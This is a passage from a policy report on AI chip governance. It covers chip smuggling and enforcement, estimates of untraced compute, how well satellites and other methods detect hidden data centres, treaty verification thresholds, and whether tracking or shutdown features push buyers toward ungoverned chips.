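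Dealers could also keep diverting legacy chips from other countries after a mandate began. Smugglers now prefer the newest models, but a used H100 with no location check would become more attractive once every new chip had one. A mandate on new chips therefore needs controls on the secondhand market from the start.

### Ordinary enforcement

Most improvements to enforcement need no new hardware, and some of them cover old chips as well as new ones.

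| Measure | What it could do about ungoverned chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on new chips | Nothing | The chip may keep working in China |
| More export-control staff | Trace them through sellers' and customs records | Investigations take months or years |
| Site inspections | Confirm that declared chips are still there | Owners can show dummy equipment |
| Rewards for informants | Reveal hidden stocks and past sales | Small schemes have few insiders |
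| Duties on sellers | Keep records going after the first sale | Sellers profit from ignoring warnings |

BIS has a small budget for enforcing export controls. According to CNAS, its 2025 budget was $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. Smugglers probably made around $140 million from three reported deals. The White House asked Congress to raise the total budget to $313 million for 2026. If the extra $122 million prevented a tenth of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, it would cost about $2,500 per H100e, roughly a tenth of what buying chips back would cost.

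More staff could also make inspections more frequent. Random checks are cheap, as the earlier estimates showed, but less useful for chips that have already disappeared, because inspectors have no address to visit.

Rewards for informants are promising because a large smuggling scheme needs many participants, such as salespeople, shippers and warehouse workers. CNAS proposes copying the programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Informants there receive 10% to 30% of the penalty and have earned over $2.2 billion since 2011. CNAS thinks several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. At the same rates, an informant would receive at least $20 million, which is more than most employees could make by keeping quiet. Senators introduced a bill for such a programme in April 2025. CNAS also proposes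 letting private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

Sellers could have stopped some suspicious sales by looking at the buyer. McGuire reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore company. Megaspeed had no customers or experience and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. A rule requiring sellers to check a buyer's owners, finances and data-centre capacity before a large order would have raised questions about all three. McGuire also points to a gap in the law, which does not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

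Sellers that vet their own buyers have a conflict of interest, since they lose money whenever they refuse an order. The November export rule gives that decision to the government for five countries. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) describes the rule as a hurried response to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. Ten days later, Nvidia had halted shipments to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). The halt should reduce diversion quickly, but it also cuts off supply to honest data centres. Location checks could eventually let BIS approve those buyers with less risk.

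Ordinary enforcement should come first, because it can start sooner and covers chips that hardware mechanisms will never reach. Location checks would then help investigators decide which sales to examine.

### Signs of growth or decline

Epoch AI's median estimates imply that smuggled compute, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), tripled between 2024 and 2025. The number of smuggled chips grew less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because much of the growth in compute came from more powerful chips. Compute sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so smuggling grew only slightly faster than the market. Officials should therefore track smuggled compute as a share of new compute, since counting chips could miss a large increase.

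Chip prices in China are easy to observe, but a rise could mean either that enforcement has cut supply or that demand has grown. The number of chips on offer helps to show which. In late 2024, CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although it warned that the data were probably unreliable. If prices had risen and a repeat of that search found fewer chips, supply would probably have shrunk, whereas more chips would mean that demand had outgrown the smugglers' supply.

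Seizures are also hard to interpret, because an increase could mean more smuggling or more searching. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars, reports that customs seized 72 servers worth about US$13 million in June. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure by October. The two shipments' combined value is less than 1% of the gap in the trade records for 2024 and 2025. If customs officers opened a random sample of server shipments each month, the fraction with false declarations would be a much better measure of smuggling.

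A smaller gap in Malaysia's trade data would be encouraging only if no similar gap opened elsewhere. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth only $13.4 million, but they show that dealers already have several routes. The November rule requires licences for Malaysia but not for Vietnam or India.

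Finished AI models may also help show which companies use restricted chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. However, a developer might have rented the chips abroad, which was mostly legal until November.

Smuggling can also decline because governments relax the rules. Epoch AI found that demand for grey-market chips seemed to fall in July 2025, when the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20. In December 2025 the US government said it would also allow exports of the H200. A Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to buy from a smuggler, but unless those chips have a governance mechanism, they add as much to the ungoverned stock as smuggled chips would.

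## Checking that nothing large is undeclared

A register can miss legally bought chips as well as smuggled ones, because a company or government can leave some off its declaration. Inspectors can check for undeclared chips by comparing the number of chips made with the number traced to owners, and by searching for the buildings that house them. The comparison limits how much compute could be hidden in total, and the search limits how much could be hidden at one site.

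### The accounting ceiling

The accounting check is a subtraction:

untraced compute = compute produced − compute traced to a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten apply it to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million units produced to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese customers held 1.12 million and other buyers held 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They take that as a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster.

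The paper calls these units chips, but they are H100e. Epoch AI's January sales data gave similar world totals in both units, about 20.7 million chips and 18.1 million H100e, but the Chinese totals differ. Huawei's Ascends and the Nvidia models made for China came to about 3 million chips but only 1.1 million H100e, which matches the paper's 1.12 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also describes Google's 5 million H100e as roughly a quarter of the world's total. The ceiling is therefore a million H100e, or about 400,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

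The compute left in doubt is more than half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and enough to complete three 10²⁷ FLOP training runs simultaneously in 100 days.

The ceiling is also uncertain, because the step from 4.5 million to 1 million is a judgement rather than a calculation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that dozens of neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute outside the largest companies. The biggest neocloud, CoreWeave, had about 850,000 H100e and has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 had less than 850,000 between them. Tesla reported another 120,000. That leaves at least 2.4 million H100e for smaller clouds, government-promoted "sovereign AI" projects and everyone else. Most of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China is probably in this remainder too. Until inspectors had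 identified these owners, 3 million would be a safer ceiling than 1 million.

Errors in the production estimate also matter. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), researchers found in April that they had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. This inflated that category and the world total by about a million H100e, as much as the whole ceiling. The totals also leave out Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

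The world now has about 50 million H100e, so the same proportions would put the ceiling at 2.5 million. A hidden site with 100,000 H100e would be 0.2% of the total, far too little to show up in estimates based on revenue. Chipmakers' serial-number records might reveal it if they were complete.

An even larger problem is that the ceiling holds only if known owners declare everything they have. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the world's AI compute to particular sites. Knowing that Microsoft owned a chip would not reassure a Chinese inspector, because the US government could ask Microsoft to run a secret project. American inspectors would have a similar worry about China, whose buyers are all combined into one group in Epoch AI's figures. Inspectors from both countries would need to trace the chips to particular buildings.

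They might have to do this thoroughly only once. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty tracked every new chip, undeclared sites could not get more. The hidden stock would then consist of chips that existed when the treaty began, and it would shrink as they wore out.

### How small a site can searchers find?

Large AI data centres are easy to detect. Epoch AI has used satellite images and permits to document 96 of them, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. If they all had as much compute per megawatt as the four that draw the most power, they would hold about 16 million H100e, or a third of the world's total.

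The rest is in smaller or less visible places. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant compute. But Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites, so its coverage doesn't show what a determined search could find.

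Koopmanschap and Barten examine how detection changes with the size of a site. The table gives their findings for sites nobody is trying to hide. The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Size in H100e | Power | Typical cooling | What else looks similar | Can searchers find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines | Yes |
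| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus factories and mines | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Up to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals and hotels | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses | Not from outside |

Cooling equipment is the best clue in a satellite image. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site with 10,000 H100e has to remove about 10 megawatts of it. The computers fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but need as much cooling equipment as one would expect on a much larger building. A row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out because, in the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

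Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a site with 1,000 H100e would normally use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals, supermarkets and offices. A hundred H100e fit in a 12-metre shipping container cooled by the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. A sharper photograph would not help much at that size, because there is nothing distinctive to see.

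Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres draw nearly constant power, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. The local utility would easily notice a constant 10 megawatts, but the load could also come from a paper mill, a chip factory or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts looks much like a cold store or a telephone exchange. Unlike satellite imagery, electricity records also require the utility's cooperation. The two methods work well together, since a building that looks ordinary may still have unusual electricity use.

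#### The classifier test

The 10-megawatt limit relies heavily on one small test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 megawatts the sample contained.

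Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open study can show that detection works at 10 megawatts but not that it fails below that, and intelligence agencies may do better.

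False alarms are also a problem. The United States alone has several million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give inspectors several thousand false leads.

The detection limit is a limit on power, and the compute that fits within it is growing. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's figures. Ten megawatts of the same hardware would provide about 12,000 H100e. If a later generation of chips did twice as much work per watt, a site of that size, still at the detection limit, would hold nearly 25,000.

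All these results are weaker when sites are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Whistleblowers, records and inspections

People can reveal sites that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production. An Iranian opposition group, for example, publicly revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it to international inspectors.

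The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. If each of *n* insiders independently has a probability *p* of reporting the site in a given year, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one insider reports a site within a year, is 0.5%. The chance of at least one report that year is then 92% with 500 insiders and under 10% with 20. These figures assume that insiders act independently, which is unrealistic because a government can vet or threaten all of them, but the comparison shows why whistleblowers are also less reliable for small sites. Rewards and safe ways to report would raise *p*, and would probably cost much less than adding satellites.

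*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that the suppliers' sales records could help reveal hidden data centres. If a supplier had delivered large chillers to an address with no registered data centre, for example, an inspector would have a good reason to visit. The paper also suggests that inspectors compare finished data centres with their designs, as nuclear inspectors do with plants, to confirm that no rooms are missing from the plans.

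For that visit, a treaty must allow challenge inspections of suspicious sites, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include them. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that visiting declared sites was not enough. Before 1991 they regularly visited those sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, including in other buildings at a complex they were inspecting. Their agency later gained wider powers in countries that accepted a new protocol.

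The right to demand an inspection does little good if governments are afraid to use it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention seem never to have demanded one, probably because a false accusation would be embarrassing and could invite retaliation. A chip treaty could reduce this fear by setting a yearly quota of inspections that need no accusation. These inspections would be routine, and a government that refused one would draw attention to itself.

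### Military sites

A government that has declared all its chips still has to convince its rivals that it has done so, which Barnett says is particularly difficult for sensitive military sites. The government cannot prove that a secret building contains no AI chips without letting someone look inside. Refusing an inspection is weak evidence of cheating, since an honest government would also refuse in order to protect codes or weapons designs.

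Inspectors can still estimate from outside the most computing power a building could hold. A military data centre with enough cooling for only 5 megawatts could hold about 6,000 H100e of current hardware. Those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven weeks, but a run of 10²⁷ would take 13 years. If the ban covered only runs of 10²⁷ FLOP or more, the two sides could agree to leave such a building uninspected. If the ban started at 10²⁴, the building could complete a forbidden run in five days, and no measurement from outside could rule that out.

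### The gap between detection and the proposed floors

All the proposed registration floors are well below the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. The last column shows how long an undetected site with 10,000 H100e would take to reach the threshold for each proposal's ban.

| Proposal | Registration floor in H100e | Detectable size ÷ floor | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
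| Scher and colleagues | 16 | About 600 | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 | 100 | 8 years |
| Aguirre | About 1,000 | 10 | 8 years |

The gap does little harm to the two proposals with a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. Under their floors, owners must declare far more than inspectors could find unaided, but a single site too small to find would also be too small to break the ban in a useful time. A concealed site of 100,000 H100e would be a threat, since it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months. Inspectors would therefore need good sales records and informants as well as satellites.

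The gap is serious for Scher and colleagues' proposal, because hundreds of H100e would be enough for a forbidden run and searchers cannot distinguish a site of that size from an ordinary business. Confidence that nothing is undeclared would have to come almost entirely from tracing individual chips, which is why so much of their treaty deals with registering chips and moving them to monitored sites.

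The size of the gap also determines how reassuring it should be when a search finds nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden site of a certain size. If a search would find such a site 90% of the time but finds nothing, the government should lower its estimate to about 2%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. Years of searches that find no small clusters could therefore leave a suspicious government almost as suspicious as before.

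More intrusive inspections would help, but they may also expose strategically valuable information. An essay in War on the Rocks raises this problem for an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. It argues that protecting the information leaves doubts that domestic opponents can exploit. A government that already distrusts its rival is unlikely to open more buildings to inspectors to settle those doubts.

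A ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP is thus much easier to verify than one on runs above 10²⁴, but it would not stay safe for long. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then three years from now 10,000 H100e could do what takes 270,000 today. That is nearly enough to complete the equivalent of today's 10²⁷ FLOP run in 100 days. Rivals could start with a threshold they knew how to verify, but they would have about three years to finish recording individual chips before sites too small for satellites to find became dangerous.

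## Whether governance features push buyers to ungoverned chips

Inspectors will have more ungoverned chips to find if governance features increase demand for those chips. A feature can add cost, create a risk of shutdown or make buyers distrust the seller. Any of these lowers what buyers will pay for governed chips and raises the value of ungoverned ones. Owners of old chips then have a reason to keep them longer, and foreign makers have a reason to produce more chips without the feature.

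### The same effect in used cars

Economists have studied this problem in fuel-economy rules, which apply only to new cars. In 1982 Howard Gruenspecht pointed out that stricter rules make new cars more expensive, which raises demand and prices for used ones. Owners then find it worthwhile to repair old cars they would otherwise have scrapped. Because old cars burn more fuel, some of the expected fuel savings are lost. This is now known as the Gruenspecht effect.

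Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured how a car's value affects scrapping, using American registration records and used-car prices, mainly from 1999 to 2009. Because other things, such as mechanics' wages, also affect whether owners repair a car, they used changes in the price of petrol to isolate the effect of value. When petrol costs more, a used Toyota Prius gains value relative to a less efficient car, for reasons unrelated to the cost of repairs. They found that a 10% rise in a car's value lowers the rate at which owners scrap it by about 7%. For 15-year-old cars, that would cut the yearly rate from 10.3% to 9.6%. In their model, the effect cancels 13% to 16% of the fuel savings expected from the rules.

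Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI chips, but the figure for cars gives a rough idea. If a tenth of the 50 million H100e of legacy chips would normally retire each year, and distrust of governed chips raised the value of old ones by 10%, the retirement rate would fall to 9.3%. After three years, about 860,000 more H100e would still be in use. That would be only 0.1% of the world's compute by then if total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but it would be enough for nearly three simultaneous training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP if someone gathered it all.

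The share is so small because the stock of chips is much younger than the stock of cars. Jacobsen and van Benthem note that 94% of American cars are more than a year old, compared with about 40% of AI compute. Nobody can make more legacy chips, so when buyers compete for them, the price also rises until governed chips look like better value again. Foreign chips are a greater risk to a governance regime, because a maker that gains customers can expand production.

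### When a buyer would switch

Buyers compare how much computing each chip offers for the money. Let *r* be a governed chip's performance per dollar divided by that of the best ungoverned alternative. Let the penalty be the share of the governed chip's value that the buyer thinks the feature takes away, through cost, downtime or distrust. The buyer switches when:

penalty > 1 − 1 ÷ r

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that the B30A, a half-size Blackwell chip Nvidia was planning for China, would offer 2.9 times the performance per dollar of Huawei's Ascend 910C. The first row of the table assumes a governed chip would have the same advantage. The second row compares a new B200 with an H100 at Stoa's listed prices.

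| Ungoverned alternative | Governed chip's advantage per dollar (*r*) | Penalty at which the buyer switches |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2.9 | 66% |
| Old H100 | 1.34 | 25% |
| Rival chip with 10% less performance per dollar | 1.11 | 10% |
| Identical chip without the feature | 1 | Any |

These ratios exclude running costs, which also favour new American chips. According to IFP, Huawei's large systems use about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's best for the same amount of computing. But if Huawei halved its price to win foreign customers, the penalty needed to make a buyer switch would fall from 66% to 31%.

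The direct cost of a location check is far smaller than any of these penalties. CSIS estimates that Nvidia would need a firmware update, at under $1 million, and a network of trusted servers, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, that is at most about $14 each, or 0.05% of the price of an H100.

Distrust could reduce a chip's value to buyers much more. A buyer who thought a chip had a 5% chance each year of being permanently shut down remotely would expect to lose about a tenth of its four-year working life. That could be enough to make a nearly equal rival attractive, but the buyer would have to expect about a 50% chance of shutdown each year to prefer an Ascend for this reason alone.

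Averages are a poor guide to some buyers. A foreign defence ministry might fear that the United States would switch off all its chips at once during a crisis. Some data centres have no internet connection, so their chips could not complete a location check. Such buyers might refuse a governed chip at any price, even if it were far better than the alternative.

### What happened to Nvidia in China

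China provides the most direct evidence of how a government reacts to the idea of these features. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, Nvidia's data-centre chip for the Chinese market. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting evidence. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts' claims that the technology to track Nvidia's chips or shut them down remotely was already mature. Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier, so a proposal about future chips had helped make a chip already on sale look suspicious.

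Nvidia replied publicly in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which it denied that its chips had hidden means of access or remote shutdown and said that requiring them would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia did not object to optional monitoring software that customers control.

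The denial did not settle the matter. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had been sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work. By October, IFP reported, regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip with reduced capabilities.

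The H200 was the next chip to be held up, after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China. The United States required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware mostly for operations abroad (*Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Tom's Hardware). For months Nvidia had orders but could not deliver any H200s. In July, *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was preparing to admit a limited number while continuing its campaign for self-reliance. The first deliveries came in August under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States was thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

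Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell throughout this period, though estimates differ widely. The table draws on Tom's Hardware, including *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

| Period | Nvidia's share in China | Who estimated it |
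|---|---|---|
| Before the 2022 export controls | About 95% | Nvidia |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm |
| 2025 | About 40% | Bernstein |
| 2025 | 55% | A separate count of AI server hardware |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | IDC, a market research firm |
| All of 2026, forecast | About 8% | Bernstein |

Jensen Huang gave an even lower figure this year, saying that Nvidia's share had "dropped to zero". This seems to conflict with IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China between January and June. Huang may have meant only new sales of Nvidia's main data-centre chips, while IDC may have included other products or deliveries through third parties, but this is a guess. IDC's figure probably better reflects what Chinese buyers received, because it is a count of shipments, whereas Huang was arguing against export controls.

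### Separating three causes

None of these figures measures the effect of a governance mechanism, because China has not yet had to choose between chips that have a compulsory one and chips that don't. No one has publicly shown that the H20 had a tracking or shutdown feature. Chinese officials were reacting to the possibility that it did, while two larger forces were already reducing Nvidia's sales.

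US export controls came before the dispute over governance features. If Nvidia's claim that it once held 95% of the Chinese market is roughly right, its share had fallen by about 29 percentage points by 2024, before the Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress or Beijing summoned Nvidia. The controls also limited what Nvidia could offer. A buyer who can get only a weakened American chip will find a domestic one more attractive, whether or not either chip has location verification.

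Beijing's policy of self-sufficiency explains much of the later fall. ABC News reports that Beijing was already encouraging companies to use domestic chips by the time Huang won permission to sell the H200. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's difficulties to American restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips and the need for import approval, and does not mention tracking.

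Fear of backdoors may still have had some effect. Officials discouraged the H20 most strongly for government and security work, as one would expect if their concern was real. But they later let in some H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, and Chinese companies have ordered millions of Nvidia workstation cards. Commercial buyers seem to have wanted Nvidia's chips all along. The security argument probably gave Beijing a convenient reason for a policy it already favoured, and perhaps a stronger case for applying that policy to government computers.

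### Buyers in other countries

Buyers outside China would be a better test, since few of their governments have a domestic maker of AI chips to protect. Critics of mandates mostly give examples from other technologies. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have abandoned or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worried about US control through its software. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Nvidia, says some countries are replacing American software with open-source alternatives. Neither names a customer that has rejected an AI chip because of tracking.

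Decisions about the F-35 suggest that governments may give up performance to gain independence. However, cost also affected those decisions, and an air force keeps a fighter for decades. A company that regrets buying a governed chip can switch to another make within a few years, so it takes less risk.

Recent purchases suggest that buyers strongly prefer American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided both companies met security and reporting requirements. The French developer Mistral presents itself as an alternative to American AI companies, but it chose 18,000 Nvidia chips for the first phase of its cloud service. India has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, so it is unlikely to buy Huawei's Ascend chips. In Malaysia, the reseller who spoke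 to Martin was happy to install Nvidia's location software if it helped get chips approved.

The Gulf and Malaysian cases are the most relevant because those buyers were willing to be monitored in exchange for supply. The cases are weaker evidence of how buyers would react to a feature that could switch chips off. Mistral bought its chips when no governance mechanism was compulsory, so its choice is evidence only of Nvidia's existing advantage over its competitors.

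### Whether a mandate would hand markets to Huawei

The industry's main argument is commercial. Flynn predicts in DQ India that Chinese companies would advertise their products as "tracking-free", and that friendly countries would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that seemed more private. He especially objects to the bill's language on verifying workloads, because customers would not want the US government to know what they were running. SIA (2026), the semiconductor association's statement on the bill, warns that rushed security features could undermine trust in American chips. CSIS thinks European and Israeli suppliers could also gain by presenting themselves as neutral.

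Some companies make the opposite prediction. According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, six firms told congressional leaders in June that verification would bring faster export approvals and "increased sales". Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of NBC's report, identifies three of them as developers of tracking technology, who would therefore profit from a mandate. Nvidia also has a stake, and a former congressional staff member quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) said the company was considered the bill's biggest opponent. Neither side's sales forecast deserves much weight by itself.

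IFP gives two reasons to doubt that Huawei's growth depends on American sales policy. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, and Beijing would create demand for its chips anyway, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. IFP made these points to argue against exporting the B30A, but they also apply to a mandate for governance features.

Supply matters most outside China. Countries other than the United States and China recently received about 12% of new compute. If that share holds, they would receive nearly 10 million H100e in 2027. If a tenth of that demand moved to Chinese chips, the buyers would need about a million H100e, more than Huawei will make this year. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese orders have already raised the price of the 950PR by about 20%. For now, an Ascend sold in Malaysia usually leaves one fewer for Chinese companies, so the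 sale moves ungoverned compute but adds little to the total.

Even inside China, Huawei has replaced only part of what Nvidia lost. IDC figures reported by TechNode imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Most smaller Chinese suppliers also grew. These figures count chips, so they do not show how much computing power shifted from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers.

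The industry's warning will become more serious if Huawei overcomes its memory shortage. Foreign orders would then pay for additional Huawei chips, and a mandate that drove customers away would increase the number of ungoverned chips. European and Israeli competitors are less of a concern, because a rule on foundries could probably cover their chips through TSMC. Until about 2028, Nvidia is unlikely to lose many sales to Huawei because of a location check. It could lose considerably more if a compulsory shutdown feature were still in force in 2030.

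### Keeping governed chips attractive

#### Benefits for buyers

A regime can offset the penalty by giving buyers of governed chips something they value. CSIS recommends voluntary verification, with simpler export conditions for companies that accept it. If this brought a buyer's chips three months earlier, an H100 rented out constantly at $2.50 an hour would earn nearly $5,500 in that time, before running costs. That is about a fifth of the chip's price, enough to outweigh moderate distrust.

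Quick licence approval is a benefit only while buyers would otherwise have to wait, so it would be worth little if the US relaxed its export controls. Governments could also offer cheaper insurance, access to public research contracts or priority when chips are scarce. Priority would be especially valuable now, and Nvidia could offer it without a subsidy.

#### Limits on what the feature can do

Features that can only report are the least alarming to buyers. A location check that cannot stop the chip removes the fear of remote shutdown, but it also weakens enforcement. Letting the customer run the software helps reassure buyers too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes Nvidia's monitoring tool as opt-in when the company announced it, but a smuggler would not opt in. Nvidia later decided to require the tool at foreign neoclouds,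 which is a sensible compromise because the customer knows about the software and agrees to it as a condition of purchase.

#### Open designs and shared control

Publishing the design would let foreign engineers check what a mechanism does. They could not do this with the Clipper Chip because the US government kept its encryption method secret. Two government agencies also held the keys. Caliptra, an open-source security module for processors that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia helped to develop, is a better model. An open design cannot prove that the delivered chips match it, so buyers would still need to test random samples.

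Shared control would address buyers' fear that Washington could shut down their chips on its own. A chip might accept a shutdown order only if the US government and the buyer's government had both signed it with their own cryptographic keys. This would work against a company that broke the rules, but not against the buyer's government if it broke them, because it could refuse to sign. The arrangement therefore suits export control between allies much better than a ban on training that has to bind governments.

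#### The same rule for every vendor

The last row of the switching table provides the strongest argument for requiring all chipmakers to include governance mechanisms at once. If Nvidia's chips carried a mechanism and AMD's nearly equal chips did not, even mild distrust of the mechanism could lead a buyer to switch to AMD. A uniform rule removes that choice among American vendors, but extending it to Chinese vendors would require an agreement with Beijing.

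The tracking requirement should apply to American buyers too. The Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States, which makes tracking look like something Americans impose only on foreigners. A domestic requirement would weaken that impression.

### Signs that buyers are switching

The best evidence would be the prices of two chips that differ only in whether they have a governance mechanism. If Nvidia began adding one to the B300 in January 2028, buyers could compare B300s made just before and just after that date. A 10% premium for the older chips, in similar condition and with similar warranties, would directly measure how much less buyers will pay for a chip with the mechanism. Regulators should collect these prices by country, since a Saudi cloud company and a Texan one may feel very differently about American monitoring.

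Retirement rates would show whether owners were keeping old chips for longer, but not whether a mandate was the cause, because a shortage of compute has the same effect. Researchers could borrow the method used for cars and study how retirement responds to electricity prices, since higher prices reduce the value of inefficient old chips more than that of new ones. If they knew how retirement usually responded to a chip's value, they could estimate how much of a later slowdown in retirement came from the mandate.

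Huawei's exports would be better evidence of buyers switching to foreign chips than its total sales, most of which depend on Chinese policy. A rise in exports from a few thousand chips a year to 5% of its output would be a clear change, but it would point to governance features only if the new customers could have bought American chips legally and at a similar price. Public tenders that exclude chips with remote tracking would be an earlier sign, because governments publish them months before any chips arrive.

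Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds will provide a first test once it takes effect. A fall in orders from Malaysia would prove little, because new American licensing rules began there at almost the same time. Orders from India and Vietnam, which those rules do not cover, would be better evidence. Nvidia could also record why customers decided not to buy, but it has an interest in blaming the requirement, so the Commerce Department should ask the customers too.
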